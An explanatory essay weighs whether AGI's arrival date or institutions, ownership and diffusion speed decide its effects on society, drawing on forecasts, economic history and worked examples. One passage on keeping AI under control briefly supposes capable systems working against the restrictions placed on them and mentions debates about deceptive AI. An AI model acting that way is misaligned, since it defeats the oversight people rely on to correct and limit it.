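# Does it matter when AGI arrives, or do institutions and the distribution of power decide the outcome?

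## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Forecasters' estimates of when such a system will first exist, called "timelines", vary widely. Writers also disagree about how much the date matters. Some hold that the quality of a society's laws, agencies and markets, and its distribution of income, ownership and political power, will decide the outcome whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2045. Others hold that a few years either way could be decisive, because a society with longer to prepare may handle the same technology much better. The two groups often misunderstand each other because "AGI", "timelines" and "matters" each have several meanings.

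### The terms

The arrival date is the year the first AI system meets a stated definition of AGI, and a different definition can give a very different year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also presents several rival definitions. One compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten domains of cognition, and on that scale OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Another is the ability to automate all of AI research.

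A survey by the research group AI Impacts suggests how much wording alone can change a forecast. Its researchers analysed 1,580 replies from December 2024, from people who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same chance of it being possible to automate every occupation only by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press. These seem to be nearly the same event, since a machine that does every task better can do every job. AI Impacts' researchers do not know why the gap is so large. At least part of those 56 years probably reflects how people answer questions and has little to do with AI.

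Some definitions include AI's effects on society. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system that could do everything would not count if regulators kept it out of use. Institutions would then partly determine the arrival date by definition, so nobody could cleanly compare the importance of the date with that of institutions. Defining AGI by its capabilities avoids this problem.

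Pace, or takeoff speed, is how fast capabilities and their effects grow around and after AGI's arrival. Two people may agree that AGI will arrive in 2030, while one expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) within months and the other expects a decade of gradual improvement. The faster scenario usually involves an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

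Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the laboratory into ordinary use by firms, governments and people. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because diffusion can lag well behind the development of a capability.

Institutions are the laws, agencies, courts, markets and norms that determine who may do what and who gets what. Examples include a tax code and a licensing office that can refuse a dangerous product. Distribution is how income, ownership and political power are divided among people, firms and states. Tax and property law affect who owns what, but two countries with the same tax code can still have different distributions. When AGI arrives, a tenth of households might own shares in AI companies in one country, and nearly all households in the other.

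"AGI in 2030" and "AGI in 2045" are claims only about the date. Neither implies anything about whether one company will have the system or ten, how soon hospitals and ministries will use it, or who will collect the profits. It is easy to read more into the year because a later date tends to bring other changes with it. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, notes that by 2035 the United States might have a different government, different leading AI companies and a different supply of chips. Those changes may matter a great deal, but claims about them need separate evidence.

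### How far forecasts of the date now differ

The newest forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by more than twenty years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the latest answers from a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in general forecasting. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026 the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065; the superforecasters' median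 is 2047. The forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools many forecasters' predictions, was about 2033 in early 2026, based on a list of checkable criteria that Sarma and colleagues consider a lower bar than many common definitions. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses "AGI" for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that this arrives before 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

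Different definitions cannot explain most of that spread. The AI Futures Project requires the most skill of the three and still expects AGI soonest, although the panel's conditions on price and commercial sale push the panel's date back somewhat. The panel's 2050 date also applies only if AGI comes this century and the panel recognises it. Without those conditions, the year by which AGI has even odds of arriving would fall in the late 2050s, if the median answers are treated as one person's. The AI Futures Project leaves out the possibility that governments or companies slow AI development, so its dates are too early for any world in which they do. Because institutions can slow development, they have some choice over when AGI arrives.

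None of these forecasts deserves much trust about the exact year. The panel answered months before 5 November, when METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published the report that most influenced the AI Futures Project. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR's researchers would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Turning this pace into a date requires extrapolation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that three months earlier even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 per cent. That is probably partly a reason to revise forecasts sharply and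 partly a reason to doubt the model.

Other recent evidence is mixed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had been much too slow and experts somewhat too slow, which counts against the panel's late dates. Ramez Naam disputes the early dates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only far shorter tasks in real work than the well-known forecasts imply. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50 per cent, where the AI Futures Project calls it likely. This evidence supports Ord's advice to hold a wide spread of dates.

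### What "matters" can mean

The claim that AGI's arrival date matters may mean that the date affects how people fare when institutions are held fixed. For example, AGI could arrive in 2028 in one world and in 2050 in another with the same laws, agencies and owners. If people fared better in one world than in the other, the date would have a direct effect.

The claim may instead be about how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explains. Across a thousand possible futures, some good and some dreadful, learning the arrival date might remove much or little of the uncertainty about the outcome. Dividing the spread of outcomes among factors in this way is called variance decomposition. A factor can affect outcomes and still explain little of the spread, because other factors vary more or have larger effects.

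Finally, the claim may be a practical one, that the date should change what people do now. Even a date with enormous effects could be irrelevant to action if nobody can shift it and the same preparations make sense whenever AGI arrives. But someone choosing between a two-year project and a ten-year one could care a good deal about the date, even if its effects on the world are modest.

### An invented example

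This example uses numbers invented for easy arithmetic. AGI arrives either early or late, and institutions at that time are either weak or strong. The outcome for society scores 20 out of 100 if institutions are weak and 70 if they are strong, regardless of when AGI arrives. Institutions have a 20 per cent chance of being strong if AGI arrives early and a 60 per cent chance if it arrives late.

| | AGI early | AGI late |
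|---|---|---|
| Chance of strong institutions | 20% | 60% |
| Score under weak institutions | 20 | 20 |
| Score under strong institutions | 70 | 70 |
| Expected score | 30 | 50 |
| *Changed version:* score under strong institutions | 70 | 90 |
| *Changed version:* expected score | 30 | 62 |

The expected score is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30 if AGI comes early and 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50 if it comes late. The score in each case depends only on whether institutions are weak or strong, so the date has no direct effect. A late arrival still scores 20 points higher on average because strong institutions are more likely to exist by then. "Only institutions matter" and "the date matters" can therefore both be correct descriptions of this table.

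The example also shows exactly how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. If early and late arrival are equally likely, strong institutions have an overall chance of 40 per cent, the average score is 40, and the variance of the score is 0.4 × 0.6 × 50², or 600. Learning the date moves the expected score from 40 to either 30 or 50, which accounts for a variance of 100, or one sixth of the total. Learning the state of institutions accounts for all 600. The two shares add up to more than the whole because the date and the institutions are correlated, so there is no unique way to divide the variance between them.

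The right course of action depends heavily on why late arrival and strong institutions go together. If extra years give agencies time to hire, learn and legislate, then delaying AGI causes the improvement of up to 20 points. But the same percentages could arise because competent governments both slow AI down and govern it well. In that case, delay under an incompetent government would not help. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes the same distinction for forecasting in general, between estimating what will happen if a condition holds and estimating what the condition would cause.

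Most people cannot change when AGI arrives, so the forecast matters to them only if it changes which project they should choose. Suppose a quick project raises the chance of strong institutions by 5 percentage points whenever AGI arrives, while a slow one raises it by 20 points but finishes in time only if AGI arrives late. If each percentage point is equally valuable at either date, the slow project is the better choice whenever the chance of a late arrival exceeds 25 per cent. Two people who put that chance at 30 and 90 per cent should therefore both choose the slow project, despite their strong disagreement about timelines.

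The scores change if extra years help only where institutions are strong. Under weak institutions, the score stays at 20 whether AGI comes early or late, because nobody uses the extra time. Under strong institutions, it is 70 if AGI comes early and 90 if it comes late. The date therefore has a direct effect of 20 points under strong institutions and none under weak ones. The expected score for late arrival rises to 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62, and the gap between the early and late expected scores widens from 20 points to 32.

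How much of the 32 points is due to the date itself and how much to better institutions depends on the order of the calculation. Raising the score under strong institutions first, while their chance stays at 20 per cent, adds 4 points, and raising the chance then adds 28. Raising the chance first adds 20 points, and raising the score then adds 12. It is more useful to argue about the inputs. A sceptic who thinks that waiting does not improve institutions, and who puts the chance of strong ones at 40 per cent in both columns, would find no gap between early and late in the original version and a gap of only 8 points in the changed one.

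## The argument that institutions and ownership decide the outcome

People who think institutions matter more than AGI's arrival date usually rely on three claims:

1. The same technology has produced very different results under different institutions.
2. Who gains from AGI will depend on who owns it, how governments tax it and who holds political power.
3. Ownership, taxation and political power differ more between countries, and between possible futures, than plausible arrival dates do.

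If this argument is right, anyone who wants to know how people will fare should ask about institutions before asking when AGI will arrive. Economists have plenty of evidence about past technologies, but they have done much less to compare the effects of institutions with the effects of timing, and the conclusion depends on that comparison.

### Who makes the argument

In *Power and Progress*, the economists Acemoglu and Johnson use a thousand years of history to argue that better technology does not always make most people better off. Watermills and windmills spread in medieval times without bringing shared prosperity. Johnson says that workers in the Industrial Revolution struggled for a hundred years before they got any share of the productivity gains in textiles and railways. The remedies the two propose, as listed in a review by The Irish Times (2023), include lower taxes on labour, higher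 taxes on capital, subsidies for socially useful technologies, breaking up big technology companies and giving people ownership of their data. A government could adopt any of these without knowing when AGI will arrive.

Acemoglu (2025) explains this history in his *Nobel Lecture* by imagining a society of two groups, rich and poor. He draws a curve showing the best outcome one group can get for each outcome of the other. Weaker unions move the society along the curve, so the rich get more and the poor get less. Monopolies and insecure property rights pull the whole curve inwards, because people invest less when someone else can take the proceeds. The choice of technology can have both effects. If firms put nearly all their research into replacing workers, the owners of capital gain at workers' expense. Past some point, total output also suffers, because machines take over tasks that people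 did better.

Acemoglu sees AGI as one of these choices. He thinks people believe AGI is feasible and desirable partly because they hold a particular idea of what digital technology is for and whom it should replace. On this view, institutions and prevailing ideas influence whether and when anyone builds AGI, and what happens afterwards.

*The Abundance Paradox*, Kalash's essay for the Canadian think tank CIGI, makes the argument about ownership most clearly. Most people now earn their income by working. If AGI does the work, income goes to whoever controls the systems, data and computers, and everyone else depends on a political decision to share it. Governments might tax AGI profits and pay a basic income. Companies might instead pay stipends to their users, in which case belonging to a platform could matter more than citizenship. Kalash concludes that the future depends "less on algorithms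 than on institutions, laws and political choices". He asserts this without measuring it, and estimating how far wages would fall is a task for economists' models of automation.

In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) extend the argument to the Global South, by which they mean regions with a weak position in the world economy, including much of Latin America, Africa and South Asia. They expect AI systems to take over decisions about credit, insurance, contracts and public programmes. Such systems favour people whose identity, transactions and output they can check, so other people can lose access to the economy even if no machine has learned to do their jobs. For example, a street trader who deals in cash has few records to check, so an automated lender may refuse her a loan. Without the loan she builds no credit history, which leaves the next system with even less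 evidence for assessing her.

Lechuga López and Lara describe three possible futures. In the best future, cheap expert advice and services reach everyone, wherever they live. In the worst, rich countries no longer need poor countries' labour or markets and bypass them. They consider a middle course most plausible, in which people who are already well placed gain most and exclusion grows gradually. Elites in poor countries would probably stay connected, so the divide would exist within countries as well as between them.

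The paper takes no position on whether AGI is near, and it says the exclusion it warns of is already visible with present systems. Unlike most forecasters, it uses "AGI" to mean a broad shift in which autonomous systems do much of the world's scientific discovery, economic coordination and administration. Under that definition, as with "transformative AI", the date depends partly on institutions. The paper offers a mechanism and maps of income, corruption and population, but no new data, so it is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding.

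The word "institutions" is so broad that it causes a problem for all these writers. Acemoglu's definition covers property rights, contract law, regulation, public education, the distribution of political power and how officials interpret and enforce laws. If nearly every collective decision counts as an institution, the claim that institutions decide the outcome is nearly true by definition. To test the claim, researchers have to measure particular institutions separately from technology and time.

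### Incomes and the rule of law

The 12 richest countries have an average income per head about 63 times that of the 11 poorest, according to Acemoglu. Most of the technology behind the rich countries' income is publicly known, so the same technology seems to produce different results in different countries. But rich countries can also afford better courts, so a correlation between income and institutions cannot show which causes the other.

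Acemoglu, Johnson and James Robinson addressed this problem using old records of disease. Where European settlers died at high rates, few settled, and colonisers set up institutions to extract labour and wealth from the local population. Where many Europeans settled, they resisted such treatment and won broader rights for themselves. Both kinds of institution tended to last. Diseases that killed settlers centuries ago should have no direct effect on incomes today, so the economists used settler mortality to isolate differences in institutions that present wealth could not have caused.

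In Acemoglu's updated figures for former colonies, a one-point rise on the World Bank's Rule of Law index, which runs from about −2 to 2, multiplies income per head by about 4.5. He suggests that institutions may account for up to half the variation in income among these countries.

The method works only if settler mortality affects today's incomes through institutions alone. This is doubtful, because settlers also brought schooling, languages and trading connections, which could have raised incomes too. The figure of 4.5 may therefore overstate what better courts and laws would achieve on their own, but it would have to be far too high for institutions to be unimportant.

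### Natural resources as a test

Oil and minerals are in one way a closer parallel to AGI than most technologies are, because they can bring in a lot of income with few workers, and a small group can capture it. The economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found that countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly than others. In their 2006 study *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik asked whether this "resource curse" depends on institutions.

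Their model has entrepreneurs who choose between producing goods and grabbing resource income, for instance through corruption. Institutional quality is the amount of resource income that a producer gets for each unit that a grabber gets. At a quality of 1, grabbing has no advantage. At 0, grabbers take everything. If resource income is R and total profits from production would be P with every entrepreneur producing, then all of them will choose to produce only when

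institutional quality ≥ R / (R + P).

If resource income is a quarter of production profits, an institutional quality of 0.2 is enough, but if it is four times production profits, the country needs 0.8. A bigger windfall requires better institutions. If the same logic applies to AGI, institutions that are good enough for today's economy may not be once the income from owning AI is much larger than the profits from everything else.

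Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on 87 countries, using average growth in income per head from 1965 to 1990. They measured resources by the share of primary exports, such as crops, fuels and minerals, in national income in 1970. Their index of institutional quality runs from 0 to 1 and averages five ratings: the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk that the state will seize property, and the risk that it will break contracts. They also controlled for initial income, investment and openness to trade.

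The important part of the calculation is an interaction term, which is the resource share multiplied by institutional quality. Without this term, the regression would have to assign resources the same effect on growth everywhere. With it, the effect can vary from one country to another:

effect of resources on growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality.

At an institutional quality of 0.5, the formula gives an effect of resources on growth of −6.64. A country whose resource share is 10 percentage points higher than that of another country with the same institutional quality therefore grows about 0.66 percentage points a year more slowly. After 25 years it is roughly 15 per cent poorer than it would otherwise have been. The effect reaches zero at a quality of 14.34 / 15.40, or 0.93. Only 15 of the 87 countries reached that threshold, among them Norway, Canada, Australia and the United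 States.

Mehlum and colleagues found the same pattern in a simpler comparison. They took the 42 countries whose resource exports exceeded a tenth of their economy and split them in half by institutional quality. More resources went with clearly slower growth in the half with worse institutions, but had no detectable relationship with growth in the other half.

The exact threshold is very uncertain. When Mehlum and colleagues counted only minerals, which are easier to loot than farmland, the interaction became stronger and the implied threshold was about 0.60. When they left out African countries, the implied threshold rose to 0.99 and the interaction narrowly missed statistical significance. Growth may also improve institutions, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of institutions on growth. Mehlum and colleagues report that the interaction held up in one attempt by other economists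 to correct for this, but that some of the estimates were insignificant in a second attempt with fewer countries.

Good institutions also have only a modest effect in the formula. Even with a perfect institutional score of 1, a country with ten extra percentage points of resources grows only about 0.1 points a year faster. In this sample, good institutions prevented a windfall from doing harm but did not turn it into rapid growth. That supports the fear that AGI could hurt people in badly governed countries more than the hope that good government would multiply the gains.

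The argument so far assumes that a windfall leaves institutions unchanged. In *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) consider the possibility that it changes them too, in which case countries with bad institutions suffer twice. A similar worry about AGI, called the "intelligence curse", is that governments living off income from AI would have less reason to look after their citizens.

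This work is good evidence that similar windfalls can have different results, but it doesn't test whether their timing matters. It covers all 87 countries over the same 25 years and doesn't estimate what would have happened if the resources had come later.

### When technologies arrived and how much people used them

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries to estimate when countries adopted them. The use of a technology follows a similar curve in most countries. Telephone lines, for example, multiply quickly at first and more slowly later. If one country's curve has the same shape as another's but runs 30 years behind, that country probably adopted telephones about 30 years later. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. In the working-paper version, Comin and Hobijn attribute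 at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries to differences in adoption.

A quarter is a substantial share, but institutions may themselves cause late adoption. Acemoglu describes rulers who block a useful technology because it could cost them their power. Suppose a ruling group receives 10 a year. With the new technology it would receive 12 a year while in power and 4 a year if it lost power, and there is a one-off 30 per cent chance of losing power after the first year. From the second year on, its expected income would be 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 = 9.6 a year, less than the 10 it gets by refusing. The group will therefore refuse unless it is impatient enough to value each year's income at less than about 83 per cent of the previous year's. A historian who saw only the adoption date would attribute the country's poverty to late adoption, even though the rulers'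 fear of losing power had caused the delay.

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separate when a technology reached a country from how intensively people used it there. On a graph of telephone use over time, the curve is further to the right for a country that got telephones late, and lower for a country where few people ever got one. Their 2017 manuscript covers 139 countries and 25 technologies, from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet.

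The average adoption lag fell from 130 years for spindles to 6 years for the internet, and it shrank faster in non-Western countries than in Western ones. But non-Western countries fell further behind the West in how intensively they used newer technologies. Averaged over all 25 technologies, their intensity of use was a little under half the Western level.

To measure the effect on incomes, Comin and Mestieri put the estimated trends into a growth model in which the world's technology starts to improve much faster in 1765. In the historical data they use, average income in the West was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. They then reran the model with one or both gaps held at their pre-industrial size.

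| Version of the model | Factor by which the West's relative income grew, 1820–2000 |
|---|---|
| Both gaps follow their estimated trends | 2.95 |
| Both gaps stay at their pre-industrial size | 2.1 |
| Only the gap in adoption dates changes | about 1 |
| Only the gap in intensity changes | 3.5 |
| *Historical data* | 3.9 |

The full model reproduces about three quarters of the historical divergence. Its results for the whole period support the view that dates matter less. If the gap in intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial size, poor countries would have caught up on adoption dates and the West's relative lead in 2000 would have been about the same as in 1820.

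In the nineteenth century, however, late adoption accounts for about half of the divergence. By 1900 the West's relative lead had grown by 32 per cent in the full model, and by 16 per cent in the version where the intensity gap stayed fixed. Non-Western countries waited around 80 years before they began to benefit from the Industrial Revolution, some 40 years longer than Western ones. The effect of late adoption later faded, but too late to help people who lived and died during the wait.

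The model gives Western countries growth of 0.80 per cent a year between 1820 and 1913, compared with 1.21 per cent in the historical data, so its even split for the nineteenth century is only approximate. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged in the twentieth century. They mention interest groups that use politics to limit a technology, a lack of roads for cars, and the availability of credit. Some of these are institutions, and some are partly results of being poor. The research shows that how much people use a technology can matter more than when they get it, but this does not quite show that institutions matter more than dates.

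### Late in one country or late everywhere

This history is difficult to apply to AGI timelines for a more basic reason. Countries that adopted railways late did so after other countries already had them, whereas a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2045 instead of 2030 is about when anyone will first have it.

A simplified version of Comin and Mestieri's model makes the difference exact. Let T be the year in which faster technical progress begins, D a country's delay in adopting new technology, I the effect of how intensively it uses technology, and g the yearly growth rate that better technology brings. Once growth has settled down, the country's income in year t is proportional to

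I × e^(g × (t − T − D)).

Dividing the income of country A by that of country B gives

(I_A / I_B) × e^(g × (D_B − D_A)).

T drops out because it is the same for both countries. If the Industrial Revolution had begun fifty years later everywhere, the eventual income ratios between countries in this model would be the same. Comparing countries can therefore reveal the effect of D but not of T, and AGI timelines are forecasts of something like T.

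The formula also omits differences between one country adopting a technology late and the whole world getting it late. A country that adopts late can buy machines that others have already improved, hire engineers who know how to run them and copy laws that worked elsewhere. It also has to deal with competitors and armies that got the technology first. If the whole world gets AGI late, the delay gives no country these advantages or problems. The nineteenth-century evidence that late adopters fell behind is therefore no reason to think that a later AGI would be worse for the world, nor is the shrinking importance of adoption lags in the twentieth century a reason to think that the world's arrival date is unimportant.

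The formula does show that a given delay between countries creates a larger income gap when technology improves faster. Before industrialisation, when technology raised incomes by about 0.2 per cent a year, non-Western countries' extra lag of 42.5 years would have put their incomes about 8 per cent behind. At the modern rate of 2 per cent, the same lag leaves Western countries 2.3 times as rich. If AGI raised growth to 20 per cent a year, a number chosen only for illustration, a lag of a little over four years would have the same effect. The date on which their own country gains real access to AGI could matter a great deal to the people Lechuga López and Lara write about, even if the date of the first AGI anywhere does not.

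### Institutions and years on one scale

Institutions and arrival dates are measured in different units, so comparing their ranges can't show that institutions differ more. A wide range of rule-of-law scores could matter less than a narrow range of years if each year had a large enough effect. A fair comparison has to measure how much each range changes the same outcome.

Income is one crude measure of the outcome. Acemoglu estimates that a one-point rise in the Rule of Law index raises the logarithm of income by 1.5. Each year of worldwide delay in AGI lowers the logarithm of income by g, where g is the extra yearly growth that AGI would bring. Losing one point on the index therefore reduces income as much as a delay of 1.5 / g years.

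| Extra growth from AGI per year | Delay equivalent to one point of Rule of Law |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 75 years |
| 10 percentage points | 15 years |
| 30 percentage points | 5 years |

How much AGI's arrival date matters compared with institutions depends heavily on how fast AGI changes the economy. If AGI adds 2 percentage points to growth, the spread of about twenty years between forecasts has a small effect compared with the differences between countries' institutions. If it adds 30 points, a twenty-year delay lowers income in a given later year by about as much as a fall from the top of the institutions index to the bottom.

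The conversion probably overstates how much the date matters. If AGI comes fifteen years late, the world reaches each level of income fifteen years later, whereas a country with bad institutions may never reach it. The conversion also leaves out catastrophe and a permanent seizure of power, which many people fear most and which no income figure captures.

Differences between countries are also a poor guide to differences between possible futures. The gap between Norway and Nigeria is little evidence of how far institutions could change before 2045 in the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based. Acemoglu's evidence suggests that institutions usually change slowly, since about 41 per cent of the variation in institutions among former colonies today may date from colonial times. If American institutions change little between 2030 and 2045, the date of AGI's arrival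 will not matter much through its effect on institutions. But the range of institutions the country could have would then also be narrow, which makes it harder to argue that this range matters more than the uncertainty about when AGI arrives.

Acemoglu also thinks that small institutional differences can have large effects in periods of disruption, which he calls "critical junctures", and he counts the present age of AI as one. This supports the argument that institutions decide the outcome, because it widens the range of possible outcomes. But it also makes the date matter more, because the year AGI arrives determines which governments, laws and companies are in place when small differences have the most effect.

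Someone who doubts that the date matters can accept all this and still deny that later institutions would be better on average, since an election or a court ruling could change who controls AI companies for better or worse. The studies of resources and technology adoption don't settle this question, because none of them examines what a society does with extra years before a technology arrives.

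## The delay between what AI can do and what society feels

AGI will not change most people's lives until somebody puts it to use, which could take months or decades. The length of this delay affects how much the arrival date matters. If AGI transforms the economy within a year or two of its invention, the two dates are nearly the same. But if the transformation takes thirty years, it may matter little whether AGI is invented five years earlier or later.

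### Three dates instead of one

Sarma and colleagues divide the process into three stages. *Capability existence* begins when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* begins when widely used products or ways of working include that ability. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

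Suppose a company has AGI running on its own computers in 2030, sells it widely from 2033, and employment statistics first show a large effect in 2045. A computer scientist who forecast AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecast no major effect on jobs until 2045 would both be right. A fifteen-year delay would not be long by historical standards. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it.

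The two forecasters may still disagree. The economist might expect AGI in 2030 followed by fifteen years of slow adoption, or AGI in 2043 followed by two years of rapid adoption. If AGI arrives in 2030, an economist who expects slow adoption has no reason to change the forecast, but one who expects rapid adoption should now predict a major effect on jobs by 2032.

Some effects of AI don't depend on wide adoption. A group with an AI system that can break into power grids doesn't have to wait for thousands of firms to reorganise. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, because a dangerous capability can cause harm before many people use it. Policies on jobs and education can follow the economic effects, which take longer to appear. A long delay therefore protects workers from a sudden shock much better than it protects anyone from an attack.

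### The case that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that nobody would need to act on the arrival of AGI. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. The first explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the weapon immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have no such immediate effects, and they expect people to disagree about whether a given system counts. They also argue that firms and governments will not learn what to do from a company's announcement that it has built AGI.

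Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument is that a new method is only the start of a long process. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, uses software as an example. The large language model is the method, and a code editor with AI built in is a product. In early adoption, individuals use it to make simple apps. In adaptation, the last stage, software might be tailored to each user. Each stage has its own speed limit, because developers have to build useful products, workers have to learn them, firms have to reorganise and legislators have to change laws. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it.

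Real work also contains many situations that developers did not foresee. Prospect describes two of the pair's examples: hospital systems for predicting sepsis, which often fail in real use, and self-driving cars, which took far longer than expected because so many odd things happen on roads. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says AI can learn to handle such cases but will often have to do so inside real organisations, on real tasks. Cotra asks whether better transfer learning could remove this limit. For example, a system that had learned from millions of programming tasks how to notice and correct its mistakes might need only a little practice at booking travel.

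Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability, which is how well it solves the tasks people set it, from its power, which is how much change its surroundings allow it to make. However capable an AI system is, it cannot do the whole job of a medical researcher if society doesn't let it run large experiments on people. They conclude that people can keep control of AI at any level of capability by limiting what it may do without oversight. They expect firms to have good business reasons to keep those limits and want regulators to reinforce them where necessary.

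The distinction is useful, but it doesn't establish that people will stay in control. That also requires every organisation with a very capable system to keep restricting it, even when a competitor gains by removing restrictions, and the restrictions must work against the system itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think both are achievable, and they reply to objections about arms races and deceptive AI in their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. Someone who finds those replies weak can still accept the economic argument, which has little in common with them.

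If hospitals, regulators and employers decide what AI may do, institutions partly determine how long the delay lasts. Two countries that get access to the same system on the same day could feel its effects many years apart.

In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's mind about their view. This is consistent, but benchmark scores can hardly test the view, so the relevant evidence has to come from what organisations do with AI.

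### A ten-year shift when diffusion takes thirty years

A simple invented calculation shows what slow diffusion does to the importance of the date. Assume that AGI's effect on society grows in a straight line from nothing to its full size over the thirty years after it arrives. If AGI arrives in year T, the share of the full effect that people feel in year t is

(t − T) / 30,

up to a maximum of 1. The table compares arrival in 2030 with arrival in 2040.

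| Year | Effect if AGI arrives in 2030 | Effect if AGI arrives in 2040 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | none | none | none |
| 2040 | one third | none | one third |
| 2050 | two thirds | one third | one third |
| 2060 | full | two thirds | one third |
| 2070 | full | full | none |

If AGI arrived ten years later in one world than in another and its effects spread instantly, the two worlds would differ by the full effect for ten years. If the effects spread steadily over thirty years, the worlds would never differ by more than a third of the full effect, but the difference would last forty years. In both cases, the total difference over time equals ten years of the full effect. This is true of any diffusion curve, as long as both worlds follow the same one, because the late world is always ten years behind the early one.

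Slow diffusion therefore gives workers and governments more time to react to AGI, because its effect grows by about 3 percentage points a year instead of arriving all at once. But the arrival date still matters. A worker who is 40 in 2030 and retires in 2055 would see 83 per cent of the full effect by then if AGI arrived in 2030, and 50 per cent if it arrived in 2040.

The shift would shrink if society used the extra ten years to prepare to adopt AI. If firms and regulators prepared well enough that AGI arriving in 2040 took only twenty years to spread, both worlds would reach the full effect in 2060, and the total difference would fall from ten years' worth to five.

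Governments can also change how long diffusion takes, by approving uses faster or more slowly or by training workers. In this calculation, cutting diffusion from thirty years to twenty brings the full effect forward by ten years, just as AGI arriving ten years earlier would. Most governments have far more control over diffusion inside their borders than over when a company somewhere builds AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor could object that the calculation has a single starting point. They expect AI to change society through a long series of improvements, many of them before any system counts as AGI. If they are right, changing only the date on which a system passes some test for AGI would matter very little. Delaying the whole series by ten years would still delay its effects by ten years. Their argument is a good reason not to treat AGI's arrival as the one date to watch, but a much weaker reason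 to think the timing of AI progress is unimportant.

### How AI could shorten the delay

The calculation assumes that AGI spreads no faster than earlier technologies did. The argument against this is that AGI could do much of the work of spreading itself. Engineers and managers took decades to work out how to redesign factories around electric motors, and AGI could, by definition, do nearly all of that kind of planning. Sarma and colleagues describe the possibility that such systems would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, while competition between firms and between countries pushed everyone to adopt them. Software can also spread quickly because it needs no physical delivery. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months.

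AGI would remove some causes of delay and leave others. It could write the training manual and the new accounting system in an afternoon, but a legislature would still have to vote, and a clinical trial would still have to follow patients for as long as the illness takes. How much faster AGI would spread depends on which kind of obstacle now causes most of the delay, and that probably varies a lot between industries.

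AI could also shorten the delay by becoming far more capable. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, suggest that a laboratory with AI able to replace its human staff could expand its workforce 100,000-fold and perhaps develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Tom Davidson models the earlier part of this process in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). He defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that training the more capable system takes 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Takeoff would last four years if effective compute grew tenfold each year, or two years if help from AI raised that growth to a hundredfold.

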